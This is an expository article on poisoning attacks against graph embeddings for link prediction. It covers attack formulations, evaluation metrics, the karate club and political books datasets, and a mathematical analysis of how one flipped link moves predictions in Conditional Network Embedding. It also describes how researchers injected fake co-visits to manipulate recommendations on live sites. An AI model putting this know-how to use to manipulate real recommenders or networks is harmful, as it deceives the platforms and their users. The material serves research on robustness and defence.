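# Graph embeddings and structure poisoning of link prediction, with the Karate club and political books networks

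## Link prediction, graph embeddings and what it means to poison a network

A graph embedding assigns each node in a network a vector, a short list of numbers, so that the vectors reflect which nodes are linked. Link prediction uses the vectors of two nodes to estimate how likely they are to be linked. Structure poisoning is tampering with the network before the model learns from it. An attacker adds or deletes a few links, and the model trained on the altered network makes different predictions, sometimes even for pairs of nodes whose links the attacker didn't change.

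*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) was the first study of deliberate attacks on neural networks for graphs whose nodes have attributes. The models attacked in it labelled nodes, for instance by sorting scientific papers by topic, and did not predict links. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, attacked embeddings learned from the links alone, and link prediction was one of the tasks they tried to damage. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness of Probabilistic Network Embedding for Link Prediction*, studied a single embedding model on two small networks, one of friendships in a university karate club and the other of Amazon co-purchases of books about US politics. These networks are small enough that one can try every change of a link and find the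 most harmful.

### Networks and their missing links

A network of n nodes can be written as an n × n adjacency matrix A, whose entry a_ij is 1 if nodes i and j have a link and 0 if they do not. Links here have no direction, so a_ij = a_ji and there are n(n−1)/2 pairs of nodes. A node's neighbours are the nodes it links to, and its degree is the number of neighbours it has. Many networks have communities, which are groups of nodes with many links inside the group and few to the outside. A link flip replaces a_ij with 1 − a_ij, which deletes the link if it exists and creates it if it does not.

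A zero in the adjacency matrix can mean that two nodes have no connection, or that nobody has recorded the connection yet. *A Survey on GNN-based Link Prediction* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the observed links as a subset of the true ones, and defines link prediction as sorting candidate pairs into true and false links. The same methods can also predict links that have yet to form.

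Facebook's friend suggestions are a familiar example of link prediction. A shop that recommends products also predicts links, in a network that connects customers to products. Biologists use link prediction to choose which pairs of proteins to test in experiments. Wang, Madeddu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of community efforts to advance network-based prediction of protein–protein interactions*, compared 26 methods. They then tested 3,276 human protein pairs in the laboratory, the top predictions from seven of the methods, and confirmed 1,177 previously unknown interactions. The best methods in that comparison scored two nodes by how much their neighbourhoods have in common, a refinement of a much older idea than embeddings.

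### How an embedding scores a pair

An embedding replaces each node's row of n zeros and ones with a vector of d numbers, where d is usually far smaller than n. Bojchevski and Günnemann used 64 dimensions, and Chen and colleagues went down to 2 when they wanted to plot the result. Predicting a link also requires a way to turn two nodes' vectors into a score.

One way to score a possible link between two nodes is the dot product of their vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is large when both vectors are long and point the same way. Another is distance, with closer nodes more likely to be linked. The two scores can disagree. If three nodes have the vectors (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 6), the first has a larger dot product with the third than with the second (15 against 4), but it is closer to the second than to the third (1.4 against 4.5). A third option is to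 train a separate classifier on examples of linked and unlinked pairs, so that it learns how to combine the vectors. Poisoning the network then affects the predictions in two ways, by distorting the vectors and by giving the classifier false examples to learn from.

Three families of model recur in the research on poisoning:

- Probabilistic distance models state outright how the probability of a link depends on the distance between two vectors. Conditional Network Embedding (CNE), the model that Chen and colleagues studied, belongs here, and it needs no extra classifier.
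- Random-walk and matrix-factorisation models learn which nodes keep turning up near one another. DeepWalk, the best known, sends a walker wandering from neighbour to neighbour and treats each walk as if it were a sentence and each node as if it were a word. Factorisation methods compress a large matrix derived from the network into a few numbers per node, and DeepWalk turns out to be doing nearly the same thing.
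- Graph neural networks compute a node's vector by pooling information from its neighbours, layer after layer. The graph auto-encoder is the version built for links. It takes the dot product of two such vectors and squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Whoever fits an embedding is solving a minimisation. There is a loss L(A, Z), which is low when the vectors Z account well for the links in A, and training searches for the Z that makes it lowest. The poisoner moves first, by choosing a changed matrix A′. Only then does training happen, and it happens on A′. In a slightly more general form than the one Bojchevski and Günnemann use, the attacker's problem is

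$$\max_{A'} \; D\big(A', Z^*(A')\big) \quad \text{where} \quad Z^*(A') = \arg\min_{Z} L(A', Z) \quad \text{and} \quad \|A' - A\|_0 \le 2f .$$

D measures the damage the attacker cares about, which might be the model's own loss after training or its error on some chosen set of pairs. The last condition is the budget. It counts the entries in which A′ differs from A, and since each flip changes two entries (a_ij and its mirror image a_ji), it permits at most f flips. The problem is hard because of Z*(A′). The damage is measured after the model has refitted its vectors to the altered network, and refitting may offset much of the effect of the flips.

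Researchers usually state the budget as a share of all links. In *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) used a budget of 1% to 5%, reasoning that nobody would notice so small a change. Zügner and colleagues doubted that limiting the number of changes is enough, so they also required the network's degree distribution to stay close to the original.

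Even an attacker who can flip only a few pairs, adding or removing a link each time, has many possible attacks to choose from. The karate club has 34 members and so 561 pairs, which gives 561 possible attacks with one flip and about 455 billion with five. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, rule out exhaustive search for networks of realistic size. The attacker cannot use gradients directly either, because a gradient gives the effect of an infinitesimal change and a link can only be added or removed whole. Every attack on a large network therefore relies on an approximation somewhere, and when an attack fails, the cause may be the approximation rather than any strength of the model.

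Evasion is the other main kind of attack. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), poisoning happens while a model is being trained, and evasion happens after it is deployed. An evader leaves the trained model as it is and changes the input, for example by altering an image so that a classifier misclassifies it. In the formula above, evasion means holding the model's parameters at the values learned from the original A.

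Evasion carries over to only some network models. It makes sense for a graph neural network, which can apply its trained weights to a changed network. Once trained, CNE and DeepWalk are essentially stored tables of vectors, and changing a link doesn't affect the vectors until the model is retrained. Zügner and colleagues go further and call evasion unrealistic for any model that learns from the same network it makes predictions about, since its owner has to retrain it when the network changes.

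### Why one flip can reach untouched pairs

In link prediction, the training data and the prediction targets are both links from the same matrix, so anyone who can edit the network can change both. In much of machine learning the two are separate. A spam filter, for example, learns from old messages and then judges new ones, which have no effect on the messages it learned from.

The second reason is that training fits all the vectors jointly. Suppose an attacker adds a false link between Ann and Bob in a friendship network. Training now pulls Ann's vector towards Bob's. Ann's vector is also used to score every other pair that includes her, so the predicted chance of a link between Ann and Carol changes too. If only Ann's and Bob's vectors moved, the false link would alter the 2n − 3 predictions that involve either of them, or 65 of the 561 in the karate club. But other vectors will probably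 move too, because the vectors of Ann's friends were fitted partly to hers, and those of their friends partly to theirs, so in principle all 561 predictions change.

Changes to one node can affect others more directly in a graph neural network, because the network computes each node's vector from its neighbours' information. Zügner and Günnemann point out that, in node labelling, an attacker can change what such a model predicts about a node without altering that node's own attributes or links.

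This doesn't establish how large the effect is. Pooling could also protect a model, because one false link is a small part of the evidence when a prediction rests on twenty links. Before reporting any results, Zügner and colleagues said that the outcome could not be foreseen, because the same dependence between nodes might stabilize the predictions or set off a cascade. The outcome plausibly depends on where in the network the link is flipped.

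### Targets and motives

An untargeted attack is meant to make predictions worse overall. A targeted attack is meant to change the predictions for particular pairs of nodes. Li and colleagues divide targeted attacks by the attacker's goal, which is either to make an existing link look absent or to make an absent link look present. Success at one goal is poor evidence of success at the other, so it matters which one a study reports.

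Attacks also differ in how close they come to the target. A direct attack flips links that touch the target nodes, while an indirect attack flips only links elsewhere. Zügner and colleagues introduced the distinction with a fraudster in mind who hijacks some accounts to change the prediction for another account that is out of reach. Link prediction has an intermediate case. Bojchevski and Günnemann forbid the attacker to flip the target pairs themselves, which would be close to cheating. Their rule does not exclude other links of the same nodes, so an attack that follows it is subtler than flipping the pair but not necessarily indirect. In their example, someone who wants a shop to recommend a certain item to a certain user edits the connections of other users and items.

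People may flip links to manipulate a network or to protect their privacy. Some research considers spammers and fraudsters, who can create fake followers at little cost, or manipulators who want a chosen group to encounter certain sources of information. Other research focuses on privacy. *How to Hide One's Relationships from Link Prediction Algorithms* (Waniek, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) considers an "evader" (a term unrelated to evasion attacks) who has left some friendships undeclared, and a "seeker" who runs a link predictor to find them. The evader drops some contacts and adds others so that the hidden friendships rank lower in the seeker's results. *IGA-LWP* (2026), a paper on attacks against predictions of link strength, credits the view of the link predictor as the threat to Zheleva and Getoor, who argued that link prediction can itself count as an attack when it exposes sensitive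 relationships in published data.

Formally, the fraudster and the evader face the same problem. Each has a budget for changing the network and a goal defined on the model's output. Making a link predictor more robust therefore protects a shop from fake customers, but it also helps people find links that others wanted to keep private. Chen and colleagues list uncovering deliberately hidden connections in crime networks among the benefits of defence.

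### Measuring the damage

Most studies report one or both of two scores, AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) and average precision. Both look at how well a model ranks pairs. Suppose a model has scored five pairs, two of which really are linked:

| Pair | Score | Really linked? |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.9 | yes |
| A–C | 0.7 | no |
| B–D | 0.6 | yes |
| C–D | 0.4 | no |
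| B–C | 0.2 | no |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen linked pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unlinked pair. Two linked and three unlinked pairs give six comparisons. A–B scores higher than all three unlinked pairs and B–D scores higher than two, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average.

To compute average precision, we go down the list and, at each linked pair, record the share of pairs so far that are linked. This share is 1 out of 1 at A–B and 2 out of 3 at B–D, so the average is 0.83, which matches the AUC only by coincidence. If poisoning swaps A–B and A–C at the top of the list, AUC falls to 4/6, or 0.67, and average precision falls to 0.58. If it swaps B–D and C–D instead, AUC again falls to 0.67, but average precision falls only to 0.75. Average precision falls more for mistakes near the top of the list, which is where a recommendation system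 takes its suggestions from.

The gap between AUC and average precision can be very large in real networks, where unlinked pairs vastly outnumber linked ones. In the protein comparison by Wang and colleagues, a graph neural network method called SEAL had an AUC of 0.94 on a human network, but the area under its precision-recall curve, a measure similar to average precision, was only 0.012. Only about one protein pair in 650 in that network has a recorded interaction, so a model can rank linked pairs above most unlinked ones and still fill the top of its list with wrong answers. Average precision therefore depends heavily on how many unlinked pairs the test includes. A drop within one study is informative, but raw figures from two studies with different proportions of linked and unlinked pairs are not comparable.

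Both scores also ignore everything except order. Halve all five numbers in the table and neither score moves, though the model now gives its best pair a probability of 0.45. To capture shifts of that sort Chen and colleagues use KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a single yes-or-no question, where the model gave probability p before the flip and q after retraining, it is

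$$KL(p \,\|\, q) = p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q} .$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two link probabilities p and q is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally changes the value. Shifts of the same size can also give different values. With natural logarithms, a move from 0.50 to 0.60 gives 0.020, while a move from 0.01 to 0.11 gives 0.081, about four times as much. Chen and colleagues sum the divergence over every pair in the network to score each flip. Since most pairs in a sparse network start with a probability near zero, a flip can score highly by slightly raising the probability of many unlikely links.

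## The two small networks: where the data come from and what they contain

Summing the divergence over every pair, and repeating the sum for every possible flip, is practical only on a small network. Chen and colleagues used two that network scientists have relied on as test cases for about twenty years: Zachary's karate club (Karate) and the political books network (Polbooks). Both were collected for purposes other than link prediction. Wayne Zachary, an anthropologist, wanted to explain why a club broke apart. Valdis Krebs, who maps social and information networks, wanted to see what the political left and right were reading.

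### The karate club

Zachary observed a karate club at a US university from 1970 to 1972. According to R Documentation's *Karate club social network of Zachary (1977)*, the club had between 50 and 100 members. The network covers only the 34 people who regularly saw one another outside the club, including the part-time instructor and the president, to whom Zachary gave the pseudonyms "Mr. Hi" and "John A." The two fell out over whether Mr. Hi could change his own pay without the club's agreement. Members took sides, and eventually the club split. Half of the 34 followed Mr. Hi into a new club, and the rest found another instructor or gave up karate.

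Zachary tried to predict from the friendships who would leave with Mr. Hi. For each pair of people, he counted the settings in which they met, out of eight that included classes, tournaments and two bars. The highest count was seven. He treated each friendship as a pipe whose capacity was its count, with information flowing from Mr. Hi to John A. A minimum cut stops this flow by removing pipes with the least possible total capacity. Zachary predicted that everyone on Mr. Hi's side of the cut would leave with him. He was right about 33 of the 34 members, but the method fixes the sides of Mr. Hi and John A. in advance, so he correctly predicted 31 of the other 32.

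Member 9 was the exception. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, explain that he supported the president and had more ties to the president's group. But he was weeks away from his black belt exam, and joining the president's group would have meant starting again as a novice, so he went with Mr. Hi.

Member 9 therefore has two defensible labels. Zachary recorded both the club that each person joined and their earlier allegiance, on a five-step scale from strongly for Mr. Hi to strongly for John A. Later users of the data mostly keep one label per person, and Peel and colleagues note that the label for member 9 is often wrong. The choice of label affects which links count as cross-community, meaning between people in different groups. The network has 11 such links if we go by the club he joined and 10 if we move him to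 the president's side. Chen and colleagues describe member 32 as Mr. Hi's only link to the other community. That is true only if member 9 belongs to Mr. Hi's group, because Mr. Hi also has a link to him.

The standard copies also drop Zachary's counts of the settings in which each pair of members interacted. They record only whether a link exists, so deleting one can remove an acquaintance from one bar or a friendship that spanned seven settings.

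The karate club network has 77 or 78 links, depending on the version. In a blog post, *Zachary's Zachary karate club* (2018), the network scientist Petter Holme describes noticing that the drawing in Zachary's paper has two people with only one friend each, while the usual version has one such person. He re-entered the network by hand and found that the drawing has 77 links and the usual version 78. The extra link joins members 23 and 34. It probably comes from a misprint in Zachary's adjacency matrix, which has the link in only one direction, although the study treats every tie as mutual. Holme could see a case for either version. The drawing and one of the two matrix entries leave the link out, but members 23 and 34 have a friend in common, and people with a common friend often know each other. The online network catalogue Netzschleuder offers both versions in its entry *Zachary Karate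 Club*.

The karate club network exists in two versions that differ by one link, and nobody knows which is correct. Chen and colleagues used the 78-link version, as most people do. In that version, member 12 is the only member with just one link. In the 77-link version, member 23 also has just one, so there are two links whose deletion would cut a member off from the network. Chen and colleagues excluded such deletions as too easy to detect.

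Karate became a standard test 25 years after Zachary's paper. In 2002 Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman proposed a way to find communities by repeatedly deleting the link that lies on the most shortest paths between nodes. They needed real networks with known groups, and the karate club was one because it had split. Their method reproduced the split with one person on the wrong side. Holme credits their paper with the network's revival. The first speaker at a networks conference to show the karate club now receives a trophy, which had had 25 holders by June 2026.

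Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2019) also used the karate club network in *Unsupervised Euclidean Distance Attack on Network Embedding*, as one of four test networks for an attack on DeepWalk aimed at community detection and node labelling. They give its average degree as 6.686, which can't be right, because 78 links among 34 people give an average of 4.59.

### Books about US politics

Polbooks has 105 books and 441 links. The books came out around the time of the 2004 US presidential election, and a link joins two books that the same people often bought, according to Amazon's "customers who bought this book also bought" lists.

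Accounts of how Krebs chose the books differ a little. According to Joho the Blog's *Mapping What We Read* (2003), he began with clearly left-wing or right-wing titles, such as Michael Moore's *Stupid White Men* and Ann Coulter's *Slander*, and followed their lists to other books. R Documentation's *Political Books Social Network Data* states that he started from the *New York Times* bestseller list and used Barnes & Noble as well as Amazon. Both may be true, since the blog post describes an earlier map than the one in the dataset. Krebs never published the network in a paper that would settle the matter.

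Mark Newman added the political labels. According to Netzschleuder's *Political books network* (2020), he read the descriptions and reviews on Amazon and marked each book as liberal, neutral or conservative. His file has 49 conservative, 43 liberal and 13 neutral books.

The way Krebs collected the data limits what a link, or its absence, can mean. A missing link means only that the pair was not bought together often enough to make a list; some customers may still have bought both books. And a search that spreads out from a few starting books has to stop somewhere, so a book that looks isolated on the map may have had many links to books Krebs left out. Amazon's full network is far larger. Physics Today's *Choices of books about science reflect political polarization* reports on a later study that gathered 26,467,385 co-purchase links among 1,303,504 books.

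Polbooks is easy to confuse with Polblogs, a network of political blogs that Lada Adamic and Natalie Glance recorded in 2005, because Newman distributes both and both concern US politics around the same election. Chen and colleagues use both networks and cite Adamic and Glance's paper on the blogs as the source of the books too, but the credit for the books belongs to Krebs. In Polblogs, which is much bigger, the nodes are blogs, the links are hyperlinks, and the labels are liberal and conservative, with no neutral group. The figures below are for its largest connected part, which Chen and colleagues use, ignoring the direction of the hyperlinks.

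| | Karate | Polbooks | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 34 | 105 | 1,222 |
| Links | 78 | 441 | 16,714 |
| Pairs, and so possible single flips | 561 | 5,460 | 746,031 |
| Share of pairs that have a link | 13.9% | 8.1% | 2.2% |
| Average degree | 4.6 | 8.4 | 27.4 |
| One flip as a share of all links | 1.3% | 0.23% | 0.006% |

### What a small network buys and what it costs

On a small network like Polbooks, one can test every flip, so there is no risk that a search algorithm will miss the worst one. The direct way to measure a flip's effect is re-embedding, which means training the model again on the changed network. On Chen and colleagues' server, this took 0.889 seconds per flip for Polbooks and 45.5 seconds for Polblogs. At those speeds, testing all 5,460 flips of Polbooks takes about 81 minutes, while testing all 746,031 flips of Polblogs would take more than a year.

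This works for one flip at a time. Polbooks has about 14.9 million possible combinations of two flips, and testing them all at the same speed would take five months. Karate has 157,080, which would take under two days. With three or more flips, shortcuts soon become necessary even for Karate.

Small networks are also easy to draw, and an analyst can look up who the nodes are. If deleting the link between members 1 and 32 does a lot of damage, we know that member 1 is the instructor and that member 32 ended up in the other faction. An analyst studying a million anonymous accounts would have no such background information to check the results against.

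It is hard to make a small change to networks of this size. Li and colleagues let their attackers change 1% to 5% of the links, reasoning that nobody would notice. On Karate, 1% is less than one link and 5% is three. On Polbooks, the same range is 4 to 22 links. Relative to the size of the network, changing one link in Karate is like changing 214 in Polblogs.

A flip also affects a larger share of the predictions in a small network. The two nodes of the flipped pair take part in 65 of Karate's 561 predictions, or 12%, compared with 3.8% in Polbooks and 0.3% in Polblogs. Even an effect limited to those two nodes would look widespread on Karate. Experiments on the two small networks are therefore better evidence about which flips do the most harm than about how fragile embeddings are in general.

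Neither network has the kind of node attributes that many graph neural networks use, such as the words in a paper, so experiments on them cannot show whether attributes would weaken an attack on the links. Both networks are also dense, with one pair of nodes in seven linked in Karate and one in twelve in Polbooks, compared with about one in 650 in the protein network that Wang and colleagues tested. They therefore hardly test whether a method can pick out a few true links from a huge number of false candidates, which is much of the difficulty of link prediction in practice.

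The karate club network became a famous benchmark because it splits in two. According to the 2003 account, Krebs started the political books network from books at opposite political poles, so he was partly looking for a gap in the middle. If the most harmful flips are the ones that join or separate two camps, we would most expect to see that in these networks. A network with many overlapping groups, or none, might behave differently, but we can't tell from one friendship network and one co-purchase network.

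### Whether the labels are ground truth

Chen and colleagues call the factions and the political leanings "ground-truth communities". Peel and colleagues object to using this term for real networks. It fits an artificial network, where a researcher first assigns nodes to groups and then draws links according to those groups. In a real network, nobody knows what process produced the links, and the labels are just additional data about the nodes, which may or may not have much to do with which nodes are linked. Peel and colleagues also proved that different groupings can produce the same network, so the links alone cannot identify the true grouping.

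Karate is one of their examples. They scored many ways to divide the club in two, using a stochastic block model, in which the chance of a link depends only on the groups of the two nodes. Two kinds of division stood out. One is close to the factions, and the other, which scored higher, separates a few well-connected leaders from their followers. When they used a version that allows for differences in degree, the best division was closer to the factions. Which grouping looks natural depends on the model, and other methods find more than two groups in the club.

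Other networks have the same problem as Karate. In *Community detection in networks* (2014), Hric, Darst and Fortunato had earlier compared the groups found by popular methods with the labels in a collection of networks, and the match was poor for every method they tried.

The damage to research on link flips is limited because CNE does not use the labels. Chen and colleagues compute the effect of each flip from the links alone, so relabelling the nodes would not change their scores. The labels are used afterwards, to describe the worst flips as cross-community. That description depends on how the network is divided. A link between Mr. Hi and an ordinary member of his faction is within a community if we divide the club by faction, but between communities if we divide it into leaders and followers.

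Treating the labels as communities is least justified for the 13 neutral books. "Neutral" describes what a book says, and people who buy one neutral book have no particular reason to buy the others. Chen and colleagues count a link between a neutral and a liberal book as cross-community, but if the neutral book sells mainly to liberals, the link hardly connects separate communities. Newman did take the labels from descriptions and reviews rather than from the purchases, so where liberal books cluster together, the labelling didn't produce the clustering.

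### Who could change such links

Nobody would benefit from altering Zachary's records, and the one doubtful friendship in them looks like a printing error. The co-purchase links in the political books network are a more realistic target, because anyone can help create them by buying books.

Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, tried something close to this on live websites. They targeted recommendations based on co-visits, the number of times people have viewed two items together. Such a site keeps a network of items, with a view count for each item and a co-visit count for each pair. To choose what to recommend alongside item A, it ranks the other items by a similarity score based on these counts and leaves out those that are too unpopular.

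An attacker who wants to promote a target item picks "anchor" items and repeatedly views each one in the same browser session as the target. With enough fake co-visits, the target appears in the anchors' recommendation lists. To demote an item, the attacker promotes its rivals until they displace it from the lists. The attacker can make only a limited number of fake visits, so Yang and colleagues formulated the choice of anchors and the number of visits for each as a linear optimisation problem.

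The paper considers three levels of attacker knowledge. An insider can see all the counts. An outsider on YouTube sees the recommendations and how popular each video is. An outsider on Amazon or eBay sees only the recommendations and has to estimate the rest. One way to do this is to create a fake item and add co-visits until it appears in another item's list. If that takes six co-visits, the items already on the list must score at least as high as six co-visits would.

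The live tests covered YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. Yang and colleagues inserted fake co-visits, waited 48 to 72 hours and checked the recommendations, repeating this cycle for about 21 days. They concluded that an attacker can make such sites recommend what the attacker wants. They suggest defences including CAPTCHAs, counting only registered users' visits, and showing less precise popularity figures, so that a video with 3,827 views displays "3500+" or even "2000+".

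If Polbooks were a live network, the same logic would make some flips easier than others. To add a link, an attacker would need enough fake purchases to get one book onto another's list. To delete a link, the attacker couldn't erase real customers' purchases and would have to push the book off the list by lifting others above it, which would add links. An experiment in which every flip uses one unit of budget doesn't account for this difference. Fake purchases would also cost money, whereas the visits in Yang and colleagues' attack were free.

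Yang and colleagues showed that outsiders can write false links into a company's data. The sites they considered rank items by counts, without an embedding, so the study does not show how an embedding would react to the same false links. Later work attacks recommenders that learn from their data. In *IndirectAD* (2025), the attacker has part of the site's data and trains a substitute model on it to find a "trigger" item that is easy to promote. The attacker then invents users whose histories all contain both the trigger and the item to be sold, so that promoting the trigger also promotes the other item.

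## Mathematical analysis: how one changed link moves every prediction

For Conditional Network Embedding (CNE), we can work out on paper how the model reacts to a false link. CNE has an explicit formula for the probability of every link, and after training, the vectors satisfy a simple equation. If one link changes, the vectors no longer satisfy that equation, and we can use calculus to estimate how they must move to satisfy it again.

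### From distance to probability

*Conditional Network Embeddings* (Kang, Lijffijt and De Bie, 2018) assumes that the distance d_ij between the vectors x_i and x_j of nodes i and j follows a half-normal distribution, which is the right half of a bell curve centred on zero. The distribution has spread σ₁ if the nodes are linked and a larger spread σ₂ if they aren't. Small distances are therefore the most likely in both cases, but large distances are much more likely for unlinked pairs. The paper sets σ₁ to 1, which only fixes the scale, and σ₂ to 2 in its main experiments.

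The model also needs a prior π_ij, the probability of a link before we know the distance. The simplest prior gives every pair the same probability, the share of all pairs that are linked. A degree prior gives higher probabilities to well-connected nodes, so that each node's expected number of links matches its degree. Without it, a hub has to sit near the centre to be close to its many neighbours, so its position can reflect less about which neighbours it has. With a degree prior, CNE had a higher AUC than DeepWalk and seven other methods on all six networks that Kang and colleagues tried.

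Bayes' rule combines the prior with the two distance distributions:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}\cdot\dfrac{1-\pi_{ij}}{\pi_{ij}}\cdot \exp\!\big(\gamma\, d_{ij}^2/2\big)} \quad \text{where} \quad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} - \frac{1}{\sigma_2^2} .$$

With σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 2, γ is 0.75. The table gives the resulting link probabilities for a prior of 0.139, the share of node pairs that are linked in the karate club, and for a prior of 0.5, which a degree prior might assign to two hubs.

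| Distance | Prior 0.139 | Prior 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.244 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.182 | 0.579 |
| 2 | 0.067 | 0.309 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.064 |

Closeness can at most double the odds given by the prior, because σ₂ is twice σ₁. In the karate club with a uniform prior, even two friends at the same point have a predicted link probability of only 24%. Increasing the distance between them can lower that probability as close to zero as training requires. Chen and colleagues also used σ₂ = 2, but they don't state which prior they used, so these figures illustrate the formula and are not their predictions.

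### A balance of pulls and pushes

Training looks for the vectors that make the observed network as probable as possible. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to x_i is

$$F_i = \gamma \sum_{j \neq i} (P_{ij} - a_{ij})(x_i - x_j) .$$

If i and j are linked, a_ij is 1 and the term pulls x_i towards x_j with a strength proportional to 1 − P_ij. If they are not linked, the term pushes x_i away from x_j with a strength proportional to P_ij. The pull is therefore weak when the model already gives a link a high probability, and the push is weak when it gives a missing link a low probability. At an optimum, the pulls and pushes on each node cancel, so F_i = 0 for every i.

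A one-dimensional toy example shows this. Ann is at 0, her two friends are at −1 and 1, and two strangers are at −3 and 3. Every pair has a prior of 0.139. The pushes and pulls on Ann balance by symmetry. If an attacker adds a false link between Ann and the stranger at 3, the factor P_ij − a_ij in the formula changes from 0.011 to −0.989 for that pair. The faint push between them becomes a strong pull, and Ann is no longer in balance.

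### How the vectors respond

To find where the nodes settle, we can treat a_ij as a dial that turns smoothly from 0 to 1 instead of a switch. The pulls and pushes must balance at every setting of the dial. If turning it slightly changes the force on a node, the nodes must move by just enough to cancel that change. The implicit function theorem makes this precise:

$$\frac{\partial x^*}{\partial a_{ij}} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_{ij}} .$$

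Here x* is the list of all the optimal vectors placed end to end, and F lists the forces on the nodes in the same order. The last factor is the new force from the link, which is γ(x_j − x_i) on node i, the opposite on node j, and zero on every other node. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the log-probability, which describes how the force on each node changes as any node moves.

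The Hessian is the reason that a change to one pair spreads. It consists of one d × d block for every ordered pair of nodes, where d is the number of dimensions:

$$H_{ii} = \gamma \sum_{l \neq i} (P_{il} - a_{il})\, I \;-\; \gamma^2 \sum_{l \neq i} P_{il}(1-P_{il})(x_i - x_l)(x_i - x_l)^T$$

$$H_{ij} = -\gamma (P_{ij} - a_{ij})\, I \;+\; \gamma^2 P_{ij}(1-P_{ij})(x_i - x_j)(x_i - x_j)^T$$

I is the identity matrix. The off-diagonal blocks H_ij are generally not zero, because moving one node changes the force on the others. Inverting the whole matrix accounts for these indirect effects across the network, so in principle a single changed link moves every node.

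Shifting or rotating the whole embedding leaves all distances the same, so the forces don't resist these movements and H has no ordinary inverse. Kang, Lijffijt and De Bie (2019), in *ExplaiNE*, use a pseudo-inverse instead, which ignores the directions without resistance. They derived these formulas to explain predictions, not to attack them. ExplaiNE looks for the existing links whose weakening would most reduce the probability of a predicted link. In a film recommender, for example, it can identify which of the films a user has rated contributed most to a new recommendation.

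The full Hessian has nd rows. For Polblogs with 8 dimensions, that is 9,776 rows and nearly 96 million entries. To reduce this, ExplaiNE keeps only the diagonal blocks, one d × d matrix for each node. This amounts to letting one node move while all the others stay fixed.

Kang and colleagues checked this shortcut on a network of 796 *Game of Thrones* characters. For each character's top predicted link, they used both the exact and approximate methods to rank the character's existing links by how much each supported the prediction. The two rankings had the same top link for all 796 characters and the same top five for 789. On an 8-dimensional embedding, the exact calculation took about 25 minutes per prediction and the approximate one about a thousandth of a second.

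They also measured how much distant links matter. For 100 randomly chosen characters, the derivative of the top prediction averaged 0.005 (± 0.02) for pairs that included the character and almost exactly zero (± 0.00007) for other pairs. One changed link therefore moves every prediction, but most of the movements in that network were tiny.

CNE is a convenient example, but the same analysis applies to any embedding method with a smooth objective and an optimum. Kang and colleagues also derived the formulas for LINE, which learns from direct links and shared neighbours, and outlined a similar derivation for DeepWalk. Published attacks on DeepWalk instead start from the spectrum of the network's matrix.

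### From vectors to predictions

The final step is the chain rule. The flip moves a node, the movement changes the node's distances, and the distances change the link probabilities. With the diagonal blocks, the effect of link (i, j) on the prediction for another pair (i, l) is

$$\frac{\partial P_{il}}{\partial a_{ij}} \approx \gamma^2 P_{il}(1-P_{il})\,(x_i - x_l)^T (-H_{ii})^{-1} (x_i - x_j) .$$

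The last factor, x_i − x_j, is zero when i and j are at the same point, so adding or removing a link between them has no effect on the other predictions, however important the two nodes are. A link between distant nodes creates a large force. This suggests that the most harmful flips will join or separate different parts of the embedding, as they do on the karate club and political books networks.

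The factor (−H_ii)⁻¹ is large when little holds node i in place. A node is harder to move the more its links exceed the number the model expects, summed over all its pairs. Uncertain pairs, whose probability is far from both 0 and 1, also resist movement along the line between their two nodes. A node with few links is usually easy to move. In the toy example, the formula gives a move of 1.51 for Ann when the false link to the stranger at 3 is added. If Ann had ten friends at −1 and ten at 1, the move would be only 0.16.

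The remaining factors determine which predictions change. When node i moves towards j, links become more likely with nodes in that direction and less likely with nodes on the other side (in more than one dimension, the Hessian can change the direction of movement somewhat). A prediction also changes more if it was uncertain, because P_il(1 − P_il) is largest at P_il = 0.5. But a node with many uncertain predictions moves less.

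### Adding up the changes

To compare flips, Chen and colleagues reduce all these changes to one number, the KL divergence summed over all pairs. This sum is the model's sensitivity to the flip, written s(i, j).

The first derivative of this sum is no help. KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so the unchanged network lies at the bottom of a valley, where the slope is zero. What distinguishes one flip from another is how steeply the valley curves upwards. For a single prediction p, the second derivative of the divergence at the bottom is 1/p + 1/(1 − p), which equals 1/(p(1 − p)). The sensitivity is therefore roughly

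$$s(i,j) \approx \frac{1}{2} \sum_{k<l} \frac{1}{P_{kl}(1-P_{kl})} \left( \frac{\partial P_{kl}}{\partial a_{ij}} \right)^2 .$$

Dividing by P(1 − P) gives extra weight to changes in confident predictions. Moving a probability from 0.02 to 0.07 adds 0.026 to the exact divergence, while moving one from 0.50 to 0.55 adds 0.005, so the first change counts about five times as much. The second-order approximation exaggerates this difference, giving 0.064 and 0.005, a ratio of about thirteen. It understates the divergence when an unlikely link becomes even less likely.

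Very unlikely pairs do not dominate the total, because the chain rule multiplies each pair's derivative by P(1 − P). Squaring the derivative and dividing by P(1 − P) leaves one such factor in the numerator. For the same distance and the same movement, a pair at 0.5 therefore contributes about thirteen times as much as a pair at 0.02. Unlikely pairs matter because there are many of them, especially when a flip brings whole groups of distant nodes closer together.

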